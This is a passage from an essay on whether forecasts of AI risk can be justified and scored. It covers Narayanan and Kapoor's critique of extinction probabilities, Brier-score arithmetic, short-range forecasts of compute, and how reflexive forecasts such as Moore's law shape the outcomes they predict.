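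A forecaster can justify a probability by counting how often similar events happened, as car insurers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero.

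Nor, they argue, can a good track record on other questions show whom to believe. Suppose that the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. On the events with a true probability below 1%, the cautious forecaster's Brier score is worse by an average of

0.01² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.000033

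Only 1% of events are that rare, so the average difference across all events is about 0.00000033. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer around a trillion questions before such a small difference could be told apart from luck.

That number depends on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect them almost equally, and roughly 100,000 questions should be enough. A simpler check needs even fewer. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, she has either exaggerated the risks or had about one-in-twenty luck (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Scorers can therefore catch exaggerated estimates of rare events when they have hundreds of comparable cases. They have none for extinction caused by AI, so the essay's conclusion still holds, though the reason is this lack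 of cases rather than a flaw in scoring.

Forecasters can reply that many events look unique until someone finds the right comparison. The essay quotes Tetlock's example of a Greek exit from the euro, which a forecaster could treat as a failed negotiation or as a country's withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics but think that human extinction caused by AI is much further from anything on record. They largely agree in principle with the writer Scott Alexander, whom they cite as defending probabilities for unique events, and object only that the estimates of AI extinction risk have too little evidence behind them.

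A better reply is that officials who avoid numbers still have to judge how likely an event is. A minister who thinks £1 billion is too much to pay for guaranteed protection against a £1 trillion catastrophe is acting as if its chance were below 0.1%. Expressing the chance in words is no safer, since Tetlock told the Harvard conference that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

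One reader of the essay raised a related objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or, as they also claim, that it would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also have to help if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict freedom must carry the burden of proof. This is a political principle, and governments don't always follow it. For instance, they keep a new medicine off the market until its manufacturer has shown that it is safe.

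### Short-range forecasts of compute

Most of the argument does not apply to forecasts of compute a year or two ahead. Forecasters can draw on years of data about training runs, chip sales and electricity use. They can calculate the compute of a planned cluster from its hardware, and they soon find out whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of milestones such as test results and economic effects. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a highly robust signal and specific dates for artificial general intelligence as a weak one, but their ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate the forecasts have been.

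Forecasters still owe the public an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider justification most important when a policy is costly and the costs fall unevenly, and the Maryland power line fits that description. A grid operator can justify its forecast by publishing its data, discounts and past errors, but it can't justify it fully if developers insist on keeping their plans secret.

The original objection also applies when officials use compute as a measure of something else. A forecast that 77 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2026 could be exactly right, and the Commission still wouldn't know how many of them are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example from the forecasting website Metaculus, where the combined forecast was a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agree with the number but think it means little for policy,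 because the question defines intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a forecast that turns out right may not have been a good prediction, because people's responses to it can affect the outcome. Researchers call this reflexivity. An optimistic AI forecast can attract money and staff and so speed up the progress it predicts, while a pessimistic one can slow investment.

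Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The American chip industry then used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the trend. Someone scoring Moore's forecast would rate it as very accurate but could not tell how much he had foreseen and how much the industry had done because of him.

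A simple model shows why this complicates scoring:

outcome = a + b × forecast

Here a is the part that would happen whatever the forecaster published, and b measures how strongly people respond to the forecast. Suppose a grid operator forecasts data-centre demand with a = 10 GW and b = 0.8, because it builds lines to match its forecast and developers go where the lines are. Demand reaches 42 GW if it forecasts 40 GW, and 58 GW if it forecasts 60 GW. Both forecasts miss by only 2 GW and would look very accurate, but the second leads to 16 GW more demand and the power stations needed to supply it.

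People respond more strongly to forecasts from a body they trust, so legitimacy increases a forecast's effect on the outcome it predicts. A forecaster that everyone ignores is easy to score because its forecasts change nothing. The more authority a body gains, the less its later accuracy shows whether it deserved that authority. This is a serious weakness in the plan to trust a body now and score it later. Scorers can partly avoid the problem by testing forecasts of outcomes that the body's readers can't affect. A British office could be tested on how much compute American companies will use, or on next month's electricity demand, since nobody can build a data centre in a month.

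Warnings cause the opposite problem, because b is negative. If a state would otherwise get 60 GW of new demand and b is −0.5, a forecast of 60 GW will lead it to restrict connections so that only 30 GW arrives. The forecaster will appear to have been wrong by half. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a version of this with an asteroid. Astronomers who expected people to deflect it would put the chance of impact near zero, and a government that therefore did nothing would be making a fatal mistake.

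A forecaster can avoid that mistake by stating what it assumes people will do, but scoring the forecast remains difficult. At the Harvard conference, Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, described success in a disaster as the harm people avoided, for example when 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. By that standard, the best warnings lead people to prevent the predicted harm. To give the forecaster credit, a scorer has to estimate how many people would have died without the warning, and nobody can check that estimate against an outcome.
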